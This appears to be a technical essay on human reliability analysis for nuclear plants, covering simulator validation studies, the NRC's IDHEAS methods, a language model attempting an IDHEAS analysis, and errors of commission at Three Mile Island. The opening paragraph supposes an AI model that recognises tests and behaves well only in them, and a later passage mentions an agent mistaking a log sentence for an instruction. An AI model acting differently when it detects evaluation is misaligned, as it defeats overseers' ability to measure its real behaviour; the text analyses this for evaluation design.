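A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly weaken the bound on its error probability. Suppose a model recognizes 2,400 of 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those because it recognizes them. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the 95 percent bound is 0.005 instead of 0.001. If it recognizes every test, the trials provide no bound at all. Testers can make tests more realistic, but they can't easily verify that a model didn't recognize them.

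Data from actual use avoid this problem, and the denominator is easy to obtain because software can log every request. The log doesn't record which answers were wrong, so someone has to check a random sample. If reviewers check 3,000 answers and find no errors, they can put the error rate for that version and period below 0.001, provided they would have caught any errors. The sample will contain few accidents, if any, which leaves the same gap as Preischl's records of German operators.

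## The Halden and US simulator studies: predictions compared with crews

Databases cover so few accident tasks that most HEPs in a PRA are predictions. Researchers can test whether a method gives consistent results by comparing different analysts' predictions, and whether it gives correct results by comparing predictions with how real people perform.

In an early test of consistency in the 1980s, the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, gave fifteen teams from eleven countries the same two problems. One was about errors in routine testing and maintenance at a nuclear plant, and the other about operators' response to a disturbance. The teams' estimates for the same failure differed by orders of magnitude. The choice of method explained only part of the spread, because teams that all used THERP also disagreed widely.

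In 1997 Barry Kirwan published a test of the accuracy of three methods. Thirty British assessors estimated HEPs for 30 tasks without being told the true error rates, which Kirwan knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed for British Nuclear Fuels. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 23 of the 30 assessors' estimates correlated significantly with the true values.

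A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin. If the true HEP is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as accurate, so an assessor who wrote 0.01 for every task would be counted as accurate on all tasks with true HEPs in that range. The correlations are better evidence, because giving every task the same estimate would produce no correlation. But Kirwan could only use tasks that people had done often enough to have their errors counted, and few accident responses have been done that often.

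### Fourteen crews at Halden

The NRC, the Halden Reactor Project and organizations from ten countries tested HRA methods by comparing their predictions with how licensed crews handled accidents in Halden's simulator. The final report, the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), covers 14 crews from one plant and 14 analyses by 13 teams. The teams all received the same procedures, scenario descriptions and background on the crews, and could ask questions in writing. The crews didn't know which accidents to expect, and the staff who analyzed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

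Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. In a steam generator tube rupture, water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into the steam system. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure and stop the injection pumps. In the complex version, a steam line also broke and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. The other accident was a total loss of feedwater. In its complex version, the water level readings for two of the three steam generators were false. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews had usable feedwater runs.

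The researchers defined 13 HFEs, plus two that combined others. These are some of the results, with individual predictions where the NRC gives them:

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed | Predicted HEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Respond within five minutes to a leaking relief valve whose indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 | 0.025 from one team; many others also too low |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator, complex version | 7 of 14 | 0.02 from one team; many others also too low |
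| Start feed and bleed before the generators run dry, complex version | 7 of 10 | Most above 0.1, but many still too low |
| Lower the reactor's pressure after a tube rupture, complex version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 from one team |
| Lower the reactor's pressure after a tube rupture, simple version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 from one team |
| Start feed and bleed late but before core damage, complex version | 0 of 7 | 0.312 from one team; many others also too high |

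The low predictions for the leaking valve and the ruptured generator were badly wrong. If the HEP for the valve were 0.025, the probability that seven independent crews would all fail would be about six in a trillion. The two predictions for lowering the pressure are harder to judge, because each gives about a 5 percent chance of at least as many failures as occurred.

The relief valve results also show how much one indicator can matter. Seven crews had a leaking valve whose indicator showed "closed", and all seven failed. The other seven had the same leak and the same five-minute limit, but their indicator showed "open", and none failed. If the indicator had made no difference and seven crews were going to fail anyway, the chance that all seven would be in the group with the false reading is 1 in 3,432. Fourteen crews can therefore be enough to show a large effect of context.

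### What counted as a failure

The procedure for a loss of feedwater has crews start feed and bleed when the water level in two generators falls below 12 percent. In the complex version, two of the three readings would never fall that far, so a crew had to notice that the readings had stopped dropping for no good reason. Meanwhile, the crews were following another part of the procedure, lowering the pressure in the generators so that a different set of pumps could refill them, but the researchers had made sure this wouldn't work.

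Seven crews started feed and bleed 4 to 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. Two of them suspected the readings were wrong but kept working on the pumps. In one of those two, the operators thought the levels were wrong and the supervisor disagreed. Three others relied on momentary readings and never displayed the trend. The remaining two displayed the trend but still missed the problem.

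The three crews that succeeded did hardly better. In one, an operator did recognize the false readings and persuaded the supervisor to act, but the crew had extra time because it had been slow to lower the pressure. An expert who rated the crews from 1 to 5 gave it a 1 for waiting too long after that. The other two crews succeeded by accident. High reactor pressure is a second reason to start feed and bleed, and both had raised it unintentionally. One had started the injection pumps early while unsure which procedure to use, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the generators as instructed.

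A team could have predicted an HEP of 0.7 for this event, matching the count exactly, without understanding why the crews had difficulty. This is one reason the researchers gave more weight to whether a team had foreseen the crews' difficulties than to the HEPs it predicted.

"Failure" often meant missing a deadline, and some deadlines came from what trainers expected of a good crew. All 14 crews eventually isolated the ruptured generator. The crews were also smaller than usual, with three people and no balance-of-plant operator, so the assistant who would normally watch the water levels had extra work. They used screens instead of the panels at their own plant, although they had some training on the screens first. The failure rates describe these crews in this simulator, so a rate such as 7 in 10 is not suitable for direct use in a PRA.

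### Why the predictions differed

The teams disagreed widely even though they had the same information. After the NRC excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the rest still differed by a factor of up to about 100 on average for the tube ruptures, and ten or slightly more for the loss of feedwater. No team was consistently the highest or the lowest. Regulators sometimes use a simple method for a first estimate, assuming it will err on the side of caution. The results don't support that assumption for any of the methods.

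Many of the low predictions came from analyses that left out diagnosis. Two teams used ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, and one of them added values from THERP itself. For the tube ruptures, both assumed that a crew had nothing left to diagnose once it had entered the right procedure, so they estimated only the probability of carrying out the steps incorrectly. This led to the 0.025 for the leaking valve and the 0.02 for the ruptured generator. In practice, the crews had to keep interpreting readings, choosing between goals and deciding whether a step applied. The team that had predicted 0.025 included diagnosis in its analysis of the loss of feedwater and identified many of the conditions that caused trouble. The other team left diagnosis out again and treated late feed and bleed as equally difficult in the simple and complex versions, although the complex one had false level readings.

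The two SPAR-H teams, one from the NRC and one from the method's developer, Idaho National Laboratory, show how much depends on an analyst's reading of the guidance. The NRC team classified most of the events as action only. In the loss of feedwater, the Idaho team always included diagnosis, which has a nominal HEP ten times that of action. The NRC team counted misleading instruments as complexity, while the Idaho team counted them as an interface problem, a PSF with a maximum multiplier ten times as large. At the maximum multipliers, these choices give HEPs of 0.005 and 0.5 for the same situation. The NRC team's predictions for the hardest events were too low and Idaho's were not, but the NRC team had quoted the manual to justify its choices. Its reviewers thought that it had followed the guidance and that the guidance needed to change.

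CREAM's results are difficult to interpret because the Czech team that applied it counted every failure mode instead of choosing the most likely one, which may have made its HEPs higher than the standard method would have. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, credits CREAM's list of cognitive failure modes with prompting analysts to think of errors that other methods might miss. But choosing the most likely failure mode was complicated and subjective, and the resulting nominal HEPs were all very similar.

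ATHEANA analysts look for conditions that could lead a crew into a wrong action, and experts then estimate the probability. The ATHEANA team often described the crews' difficulties well. Its HEPs for the tube ruptures mostly didn't match the crews' performance, but its HEPs for the loss of feedwater matched very closely. Between the two sets of predictions, the team attended a workshop where it saw how the same crews had handled part of the tube ruptures, and it adjusted its expectations. It also had a former trainer who could recall how often crews had failed in similar exercises. The close match suggests that knowing the crews helps a great deal, but it is weak evidence that another team would do as well with ATHEANA at an unfamiliar plant.

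Across all the methods, teams that looked for specific ways a crew could fail tended to give better explanations than teams that mainly rated PSFs, but their HEPs were not reliably closer to the results. Some teams identified the right difficulty but barely changed the HEP. A few teams' HEPs differed by less than a factor of ten between the easiest and hardest events.

### Recovery after a first failure

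For late feed and bleed, the predictions were too pessimistic. Most analysis teams reasoned that a crew that had missed the first deadline was likely to miss the second, so they used THERP's dependence equations to raise the human error probability. All seven crews recovered, though one had only a minute left.

The plant had changed in the meantime. Once the generators were dry, the three level readings became flat lines at different heights, which made the false instruments easier to spot. The researchers had also shut down the pump for crews that had obtained water from the other pumps, so those crews no longer had a competing task. A rating based on whether the same people are working in the same room does not account for either change. The NRC concluded that every method needed a better treatment of dependence.

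The seven recoveries are good evidence against high dependence in this scenario, but hardly any against moderate dependence. Under high dependence the HEP would be at least 0.5, so seven independent crews would all recover less than 1 percent of the time. Under moderate dependence the HEP would be at least 1/7, so they could all recover up to about 34 percent of the time.

### Separating the analyst from the method

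At Halden, only the two SPAR-H teams used exactly the same method, so for most methods the researchers couldn't clearly separate flaws in the method from mistakes in applying it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment that addressed this problem. Nine teams made predictions for crews at an American plant. Two teams used ASEP, two used SPAR-H, two used ATHEANA, and three used a pair of methods from the American electricity industry that combine decision trees with a time-based model. The teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers, as they would for a real PRA.

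The US study had even fewer crews than the Halden study. Four crews each faced three scenarios: a loss of feedwater followed by a tube rupture, a loss of cooling water to the reactor's main pumps, and an ordinary tube rupture. A simulator problem kept one crew from completing one scenario. The study reported results for four HFEs. All four crews failed at one, three of the four failed at another, and none failed at the other two, one of which had results from only three crews.

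In most cases the predicted HEPs fell as the events became easier, and they varied less than in the Halden study. Teams using the same method usually predicted HEPs within about a factor of ten of each other, and the ASEP teams were somewhat more consistent than the SPAR-H teams. Many predictions for the hardest event were again too low.

To find out why teams using the same method disagreed, the reviewers compared their analyses event by event and traced each difference to the point where the analyses diverged. They attributed some differences to the method, for example when its guidance didn't specify how finely to divide a task or how to estimate the time it required. They attributed others to the analysts, who drew different conclusions from interviews with the trainers or gave different credit for recovery. Some differences came from both the method and the analysts. When a method had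 no PSF for a problem that an analyst considered important, the analyst might stretch another PSF to cover it, and different analysts might choose different PSFs.

This sorting required judgment. Forester and colleagues attribute the use of different models for carrying out an action to the analysts, even though the methods allowed the choice. One could equally attribute it to a method that includes two models without instructions for when to use each. The comparison is still more informative than the spread of the final numbers, because it shows what an improved manual would have to specify.

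Some of the agreement between teams was also superficial. Teams sometimes reached similar human error probabilities for different reasons or divided them differently between diagnosis and action. Suppose one team estimates 0.09 for diagnosis and 0.01 for action, and another estimates the reverse. Both report about 0.1, but the first would recommend clearer instruments and the second easier controls, and at least one of those recommendations would address the wrong problem.

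It isn't clear how much of the improvement since Halden came from the plant visits. Forester and colleagues note that some analysts had taken part in both studies and most knew the earlier results, so they had probably learned what reviewers would look for. American analysts may also have found American crews easier to predict.

### Ranking and absolute accuracy

Neither experiment had enough crews to validate the small human error probabilities that many probabilistic risk assessments contain. Crew failures make a stronger test, but the researchers had to hide instruments, combine faults and set tight deadlines to produce them. A method that does well on those events may still be wrong about ordinary ones.

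The experiments refuted several predictions. A method that gives an HEP of 0.02 for a task that half the crews fail has a serious problem, and testing more crews wouldn't change that conclusion. To count as validated by these studies, a method would have to give high HEPs where crews often failed, put the events in roughly the right order and identify the actual difficulties. No method met that standard consistently.

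The researchers at Halden gave more weight to the ranking of events by difficulty than to the match between predicted and observed HEPs, because they could compare the difficulty of events even when no crew had failed. Taken together, the teams' predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture events in the right order. They barely distinguished among the five easier ones, and the crews' results didn't separate all of those either. In the loss of feedwater, the teams generally ranked the late attempt as harder than the first, although the first was harder. Many individual teams also got the order wrong.

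The experimenters and reviewers agreed on the ranking used for comparison after considering failures, near misses and how much trouble the successful crews had. They didn't adjust it to fit the predictions, but it still partly reflects expert opinion, and a team of similar experts might agree with it because they share that opinion.

Ranking is enough for some decisions. A plant that can improve training for only three tasks mainly needs to know which three are worst. A PRA also needs the absolute values. If every HEP were ten times too low, the HEPs would still be in the right order, but the PRA would understate the likelihood of an accident that depended on one human failure by a factor of ten. It would understate the likelihood of one that depended on two independent failures by a factor of 100, so it could rank the accidents in the wrong order.

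Critics of HRA can reasonably conclude that one team's estimate of an HEP deserves little confidence. Estimates from experienced teams given the same information differed by a factor of 100, and some of the largest errors made the plant look safer than it was. Ordinary practice may be worse, since some of the Halden teams included developers of the method they used.

Defenders of the methods, including the researchers who ran the studies, point out that every method identified some of the conditions that affected the crews and that predicted error probabilities were generally higher for harder tasks. The NRC concluded that HRA can predict crew performance but needs important improvements. That seems fair for the explanations but too generous for many of the probability estimates. Because no method consistently outperformed the others, the NRC proposed combining a detailed search for ways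 to fail with a more structured calculation. It was already developing such a method, IDHEAS, with the American electricity industry's research institute.

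## IDHEAS: the US regulator's method built on mental functions

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single HRA method or guidance on which method to use when. In response, the staff developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), a family of methods that classify errors by the mental function that failed. Many of the disagreements between teams in the simulator studies came from weak guidance on how to study a task before estimating its HEP, which strengthened the case for IDHEAS. The NRC also had to assess jobs that older methods hardly covered, such as connecting portable pumps and generators outside the control room.

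The names in the family are easy to confuse:

| Part | Purpose | Where its probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-G (NUREG-2198, 2021) | A general framework for building HRA methods | It offers several approaches |
| IDHEAS At-Power (NUREG-2199, 2017) | Control-room crews responding to faults at a running plant | Expert estimates, arranged in decision trees |
| IDHEAS-ECA (NUREG-2256, 2022) | Assessing events and plant conditions, including shutdowns, outside hazards and work in the field | Values that NRC staff derived from IDHEAS-DATA, with some judgment |
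| IDHEAS-DATA | A collection of human error data | Simulators, operating records and published studies |

The IDHEAS family also includes IDHEAS-DEP, the guidance on dependence. The NRC developed the at-power version with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research organization.

### One estimate from start to finish

The formulas and values here come from the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The method has five cognitive failure modes: failures of detection (noticing cues), understanding (making sense of them), decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Each mode after detection assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. So if a crew misdiagnoses the accident and, as a result, competently carries out the wrong plan, this is a failure of understanding, not execution.

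After describing the scenario and defining the HFE, the analyst divides the HFE into critical tasks, the steps that must succeed. A separate critical task makes sense where the conditions change, for example where the control room hands a job to a crew in the field. The NRC's worked example, the failure to start feed and bleed, has only one critical task because the same crew does everything in the control room.

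The analyst then considers twenty PSFs, which the NRC calls performance-influencing factors. Three of them set a base probability for each failure mode: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. They combine as

*P*base = 1 − (1 − *P*information)(1 − *P*familiarity)(1 − *P*complexity).

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the base is 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other modes. The remaining 17 PSFs have weights. A weight *w* is the error rate with a bad condition present divided by the rate without it. The probability of a failure mode is

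*P*mode = *P*base × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] / *R*,

where *R* is a credit for recovery. It equals 1 unless the analyst can justify more. The NRC gives no standard values for *R* and warns that the base probabilities already reflect people who check their own work or have a colleague check it.

In the feed-and-bleed example, the crew has to pick out the falling water levels among several other signals, and the procedure tells it to act quickly:

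| Failure mode | Base probability | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 (a few competing signals) | 1 | 0.003 |
| Understanding | 0.001 (no difficulty) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.001 (no difficulty) | 1.2 (emotional stress) | 0.0012 |
| Action execution | 0.001 (many simple steps) | 3 (time pressure) | 0.003 |
| Interteam coordination | Does not apply | | |

The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is

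*P*c = 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997 = 0.0082.

A crew can also do everything correctly and run out of time. The NRC estimates that the job takes about 8 to 11 minutes and that the crew has about 18 to 22. It treats both times as lognormal distributions and calculates a probability *P*t of 0.000048 that the required time exceeds the available time. The HEP is

1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t) = 0.0082.

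The NRC's SPAR-H estimate for the same HFE is 0.02, and the geometric mean of ten industry estimates is 0.013. These are close by the standards of HRA, but the SPAR-H analysis leaves out diagnosis and attributes the HEP to barely adequate time and high stress. In the IDHEAS-ECA analysis, running out of time adds little to the HEP, and more than half of it comes from detection, understanding and decisionmaking, so a plant using this analysis would look for different improvements than one using SPAR-H.

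The result also changes sharply with the information available. If a key reading were misleading, as the water levels were at Halden, the base probability of an error in understanding would be 0.3 instead of 0.001.

### Adding weights instead of multiplying them

In the SPAR-H example, stress, complexity and an ambiguous procedure had multipliers of 2, 5 and 5, whose product is 50. If these multipliers were IDHEAS-ECA weights, the combined factor would be 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. With a base probability of 0.01, adding gives an HEP of 0.1 and multiplying gives 0.5.

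Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts fail under good conditions. Stress alone would cause 10 more failures, and each of the other two conditions alone would cause 40 more. With all three present, adding the weights gives 100 failures. Multiplying them gives 500, and the extra 400 would be failures that occur only because the conditions are present together.

When conditions overlap, adding their effects overestimates the HEP less than multiplying them does. In the earlier example of stress that merely accompanied time pressure, the true HEP was 0.05 and multiplication gave 0.17. Adding the same two factors gives 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 2.4) = 0.074, which is still too high but much closer. When conditions make each other worse, adding will underestimate the HEP. The NRC acknowledges that a simple sum doesn't always fit the data and lists interactions between PSFs as future work.

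IDHEAS-ECA still multiplies the sum of the weights by the base probability, so it matters whether the analyst treats a difficulty as part of the base or as a weight. Suppose a procedure leaves the crew to choose between several strategies. If the analyst counts this as task complexity, decisionmaking gets a base probability of 0.012, but if the analyst counts it as a procedure that requires judgment, it gets a weight of 1.6, which raises the lowest base probability from 0.001 to only 0.0016. The NRC tells analysts to consider the base PSFs first and not to count the same difficulty again.

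That rule doesn't settle every case. Having no colleague to check the work is listed under both staffing, with a weight of 1.1, and work processes, with a weight of 10 for detection and execution. Two careful analysts could agree that nobody was checking and still get HEPs that differ by a factor of nine.

The staffing weights are placeholders and don't show that staffing has little effect. Where studies showed that a condition harms performance but didn't provide usable error rates, the NRC assigned a weight of 1.1 or 1.2. All six staffing problems have a weight of 1.1 for every failure mode, so a decisionmaker's lack of necessary knowledge raises the estimated probability of a bad decision by only 10 percent.

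### Error data from other industries

Data from nuclear operations are scarce, so IDHEAS-DATA also draws on aviation, medicine, driving and laboratory experiments. NRC staff classify each result by the mental function that failed and the conditions present. A missed instrument reading in a cockpit and a missed alarm in a control room can both count as evidence about detection. When the staff derived values for IDHEAS-ECA from this collection, they trusted systematic data from nuclear operations most and experiments on students least. They based each value on the better data and adjusted it with the rest. When a study mixed several conditions, they fitted a value or took the middle of the plausible range.

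Some of the resulting weights are:

- Sleep deprivation doubles the probability of failing at detection but raises it by only 21 percent for understanding and 11 percent for decisionmaking.
- Heavy smoke or fog multiplies failures of detection and execution by 5.
- Listening for a signal while doing another listening task multiplies failures of detection by 20.

The tables in the IDHEAS-ECA manual don't list the studies behind each weight, so a reader can't tell from them whether the weight for sleep deprivation comes mainly from studies of pilots, doctors, drivers or students. The NRC planned to document the studies separately.

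Pooling the data assumes that a condition has the same proportional effect in different jobs. This is more plausible than assuming equal error rates, and it partly answers Swain's warning about laboratory data, but it is a strong assumption. Suppose drivers miss 2 percent of road signs when rested and 4 percent when tired, which gives a weight of 2. With that weight, an operator who misses one alarm in 10,000 when rested would miss two when tired. If tiredness instead makes anyone inattentive an extra 2 percent of the time, the operator would miss about 200 in 10,000.

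Difficult laboratory tasks can also understate the effect of a bad condition. If people fail a task 20 percent of the time under good conditions, a bad condition can multiply their failure rate by at most five. The same condition might multiply the failure rate by much more on a task that people almost never fail.

The base probabilities are harder to transfer because they are error rates, not ratios. Even within nuclear simulators, the HuREX and SACADA values for detection tasks range from 0.00043 to 0.013, partly because HuREX's tasks are smaller. An analyst who knows only that a task involves detection therefore knows little about its HEP.

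The German plant records allow a rough check on execution. They gave an HEP of 0.0016 for pressing a neighboring button, with a 90 percent range that starts at 0.00018. IDHEAS-ECA has a weight of 1.2 for a similar control within reach. Applied to the lowest base, this weight gives 0.00012, just below the German range. If the analyst decides that the job has "many steps", the base rises to 0.001 and the result is 0.0012, close to the German value. The German estimate is biased upward, so the comparison doesn't refute either number, but the IDHEAS-ECA result changes tenfold depending on whether the analyst counts the steps as many.

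### Agreement between analysts

The fullest published test of consistency concerns the at-power version, which has 15 "crew failure modes" and a decision tree for each. These modes are more specific than the five cognitive failure modes. In *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016) had two teams from industry and two from the NRC analyze five HFEs after a two-day course, and added their own analysis as a fifth team.

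The teams' HEPs differed by a factor of about ten for three of the HFEs, about 100 for the easiest HFE (isolating a ruptured steam generator with three hours available), and about 1,000 for reducing the reactor's pressure after a small leak. For a loss of feedwater with a misleading flow reading, all five teams chose the same dominant failure mode, but they split among three neighboring branches of its decision tree, and their HEPs differed tenfold. For another HFE, the teams got similar HEPs but disagreed about which failure was most likely.

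Liao and colleagues found no strong evidence of consistency, but they found it easy to trace a disagreement to the choice that caused it. This is an advantage over methods that rely on an expert's overall impression. The drawback was time, as most teams needed about 38 hours for each HFE and expected to need 16 to 24 even with practice.

IDHEAS-ECA should be less sensitive to a single yes-or-no choice, because analysts can rate some conditions on a scale from 1 to 10. But there is less evidence on whether its analysts agree with each other. In 2019 six analysts used its software to estimate HEPs for work with portable equipment, but they skipped studying the scenario and defining the tasks. The NRC says this exercise neither verified nor validated the method.

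A second NRC analysis of feed and bleed is more informative, although two of its five authors had helped to write the method. In *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues (2023) got an HEP of about 0.004, half the value in the manual. They decided that the crew had no real decision to make, because the procedure required feed and bleed, and that the switches were simple enough for the lowest execution probability. Both choices are defensible, but both contradict the manual's example. The assumed accidents differ somewhat, but that doesn't explain why the manual describes operating the same pumps and valves as "many steps" when the 2023 analysis treats it as simple.

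Hunter and colleagues also show how much the result depends on two smaller judgments. The first is the error factor on the time required. They estimated that the crew needs about 5 minutes and has 20. With an error factor of 2, the probability of running out of time is 0.0005. With an error factor of 3, it is 0.02, which would raise the HEP from about 0.004 to more than 0.02. The second judgment was to count the alarms for the power loss and for the failed feedwater as two competing signals. An analyst who saw no overload there would use 0.0001 for detection instead of 0.003, and the HEP would fall below 0.002. Hunter and colleagues write that the guidance on both points was still in development.

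The method does distinguish between easy and hard versions of the accident. If the crew might delay feed and bleed because it hopes to restore another water supply, Hunter and colleagues' estimate rises tenfold, to 0.04. The NRC's plant models had used 0.02 for nearly every such accident at every pressurized water reactor. Giving each situation its own value is an improvement, even if the values are uncertain.

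EPRI continues to use its own approach, which includes decision trees for the causes of an error. These trees provide numerical credits for recovery, whereas IDHEAS-ECA leaves the credit to the analyst. The NRC considers the basis for EPRI's credits unclear. Jeffery Julius and Kaydee Gunter of the consultancy Jensen Hughes and Mary Presley of EPRI directly compared the two approaches at ANS's 19th International Conference on Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Analysis (PSA 2025) in June 2025. Use of IDHEAS-ECA is spreading. Chinese researchers applied it to severe accidents in 2025, and by 2026 others were considering it for highly automated microreactors.

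### A language model as the analyst

An analysis that takes a team 38 hours is a good candidate for automation. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 to write two steam generator tube rupture scenarios, one simple and one complicated, and then analyze them with IDHEAS-ECA. They gave it no plant data or procedures. The analysis identified human failure events, failure modes and performance shaping factors, but didn't calculate any human error probabilities. Two experts on the method reviewed it.

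The model's reactor scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic alarms, procedures and time limits, though some of the settings may have come from different plant designs. Its use of the method was much worse. It skipped the scenario description, timeline and task analysis, and began with a list of six HFEs. It replaced interteam coordination with "teamwork", rated some PSFs as positive although IDHEAS-ECA has no such rating, and made up codes for failure modes. It also named the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities.

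The experts also objected that the model had treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate HFEs, when crews do them together and each affects the other. Some of the human teams in Liao and colleagues' test made much the same mistake after two days of training. Hildebrandt and Arigi had no human analysts for comparison, so their test can't show how far the model fell short of an ordinary analyst.

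Hildebrandt and Arigi thank J. Xing and J.Y. Chang for the review, apparently two of the method's authors. They are as well placed as anyone to spot a departure from the method, but they were judging whether the model had followed it, not whether its account of the accident would match what crews do. Hildebrandt and Arigi don't mention giving the model the manual. If they didn't, providing the text and the standard worksheet might eliminate some of its errors. Opus 4.1 is well behind the models available in late 2026, so the list of errors is probably also out of date.

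Hildebrandt and Arigi suggest connecting models to a structured database of methods and plant systems, training them on correct analyses, or limiting them to drafting under supervision. Supervision is important because one model wrote both the scenario and the analysis here, so they could share a mistake about the plant. This would be less likely if a plant engineer wrote the scenario.

Researchers could easily measure a model's consistency by having it analyze the same HFE 100 times and comparing the resulting failure modes and HEPs, which would be impractical with human teams. Close agreement would show only that the model repeats its judgments, so researchers would still need crew data to find out whether those judgments were right.

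### Whether the failure modes fit AI errors

The five failure modes are easy to assign to an AI system's mistakes, but they may not explain why the mistakes happened. In Hildebrandt and Arigi's test, leaving out the timeline looks like a failure of execution, and confusing teamwork with interteam coordination looks like a failure of understanding. If a human analyst had made these errors, the remedy might be a checklist for the omission and more training for the confusion. But Hildebrandt and Arigi suspect that the model's training data mixed several HRA methods, which could have caused both errors.

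The probabilities transfer to language models even less well than the labels do. IDHEAS-ECA gives understanding a base failure probability of 0.05 when an operator has to make sense of 11 to 15 messages, and 0.3 for more than 20, because human working memory is limited. A language model can read hundreds of messages at once, although it may still overlook the important one. The weights for sleep deprivation and cold hands don't apply to it. The method also has no PSF to cover an AI agent mistaking a sentence in a maintenance log for an instruction.

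Testers can check whether a failure mode identifies the actual cause of a failure, because they can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated accidents. The testers rerun those 100 but point out the alarm that mattered, and the agent succeeds in 70. This suggests that detection was often the problem. They also need to rerun the 100 without the hint, since an agent whose answers vary will sometimes succeed on a second attempt. If it succeeds in 40 of these reruns, the hint accounts for only about 30 of the 70 successes.

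The hint might also reveal the diagnosis, and then the test would measure understanding as well as detection. Testers could try hints that identify the alarm without explaining it, and check whether redesigning an agent to notice alarms more reliably improves its performance by the predicted amount in new accidents. If it does, detection is a useful part of the model and can have its own measured probability. If it doesn't, an analyst would do better to measure the failure rate of the whole task.

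## Three Mile Island and Germanwings: wrong actions and deliberate ones

Most of the failures described so far are omissions, such as a crew not starting feed and bleed. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically and the operators turned it down.

Seconds after the plant lost its main feedwater, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and stuck open. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. About two minutes later the pressure fell sharply, and two large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into this tank, so the level reading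 on its gauge kept rising while the reactor was losing water.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that training had conditioned the operators to keep the pressurizer's water level within limits, and that they feared the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. They therefore cut the injection of cooling water to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. If they had left the injection pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open.

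### Why a list of required actions leaves this out

The fault tree for emergency injection contains events such as "pump fails to start" and "operator fails to start pump". Neither happened at Three Mile Island, so a PRA built from such events would have counted the injection as a success. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) identifies an error of commission by its effect, which is that something the plant needs becomes unavailable.

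An analyst could add "operator wrongly stops injection" to the tree. But a control room has hundreds of switches, and nobody has a list of all the wrong actions a crew could take, since the procedures list the correct ones. Forbidding crews to stop the injection wouldn't work either, because they have to stop it after a steam generator tube rupture, so their choice depends on which accident they think they are in.

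### ATHEANA's search for error-forcing contexts

The NRC (2000) published the full version of ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, partly to deal with errors of commission. It assumes that well-trained crews seldom cause serious accidents through random carelessness. In its 2007 user's guide, the NRC cites Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and an Air Florida crash in Washington, in which ice on a pressure probe made the thrust readings too high. In each case, the crew faced a situation that their training or instruments had not prepared them for.

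An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and PSFs that makes an unsafe action more likely. To find such contexts, the analyst starts with the accident as the PRA assumes it and looks for plausible deviations that would mislead a crew, such as a leak in an unusual place. The probability of the HFE is then a sum over the contexts:

*P*(HFE) = Σ *P*(context) × *P*(unsafe action in that context) × *P*(no recovery).

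Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, collects worked examples, including several for the act that ruined Three Mile Island, stopping injection while the reactor is losing water:

| Method | Situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| French risk study, partly from THERP | Normal procedures and instruments, with chances to correct the error | 0.000054 |
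| Swiss pilot study, using THERP | The same, under stress | 0.000064 |
| MDTA | Crew mistakes the leak for a steam leak; two chances to recover | 0.00013 |
| ATHEANA | Leak from a broken pipe or vessel | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| ATHEANA | Leak through a relief valve that falsely shows "closed" | up to 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| ATHEANA | Leak through a stuck safety valve | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

In the ATHEANA rows, the first factor is the probability of the context, and the second is the probability that the crew stops the injection in that context. For a broken pipe or vessel, the context is a break in the pressurizer or in the pipe that connects it to the circuit. The analysts assumed that a stuck safety valve would always mislead the crew.

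The three ATHEANA values apply to different leaks, so they can't simply be added. Suppose, with invented shares, that 70 percent of small leaks come from pipes or vessels, 20 percent from relief valves and 10 percent from safety valves. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.017.

More than half of this comes from the rarest kind of leak. The ATHEANA result is over 250 times the THERP-based estimates, partly because those estimates account for the chance of correcting the error and the ATHEANA analysis doesn't. Reer's main explanation is that the THERP-based studies assumed a single, ordinary context with working instruments and a suitable procedure, and nobody knows whether an estimate for that context also covers unusual ones.

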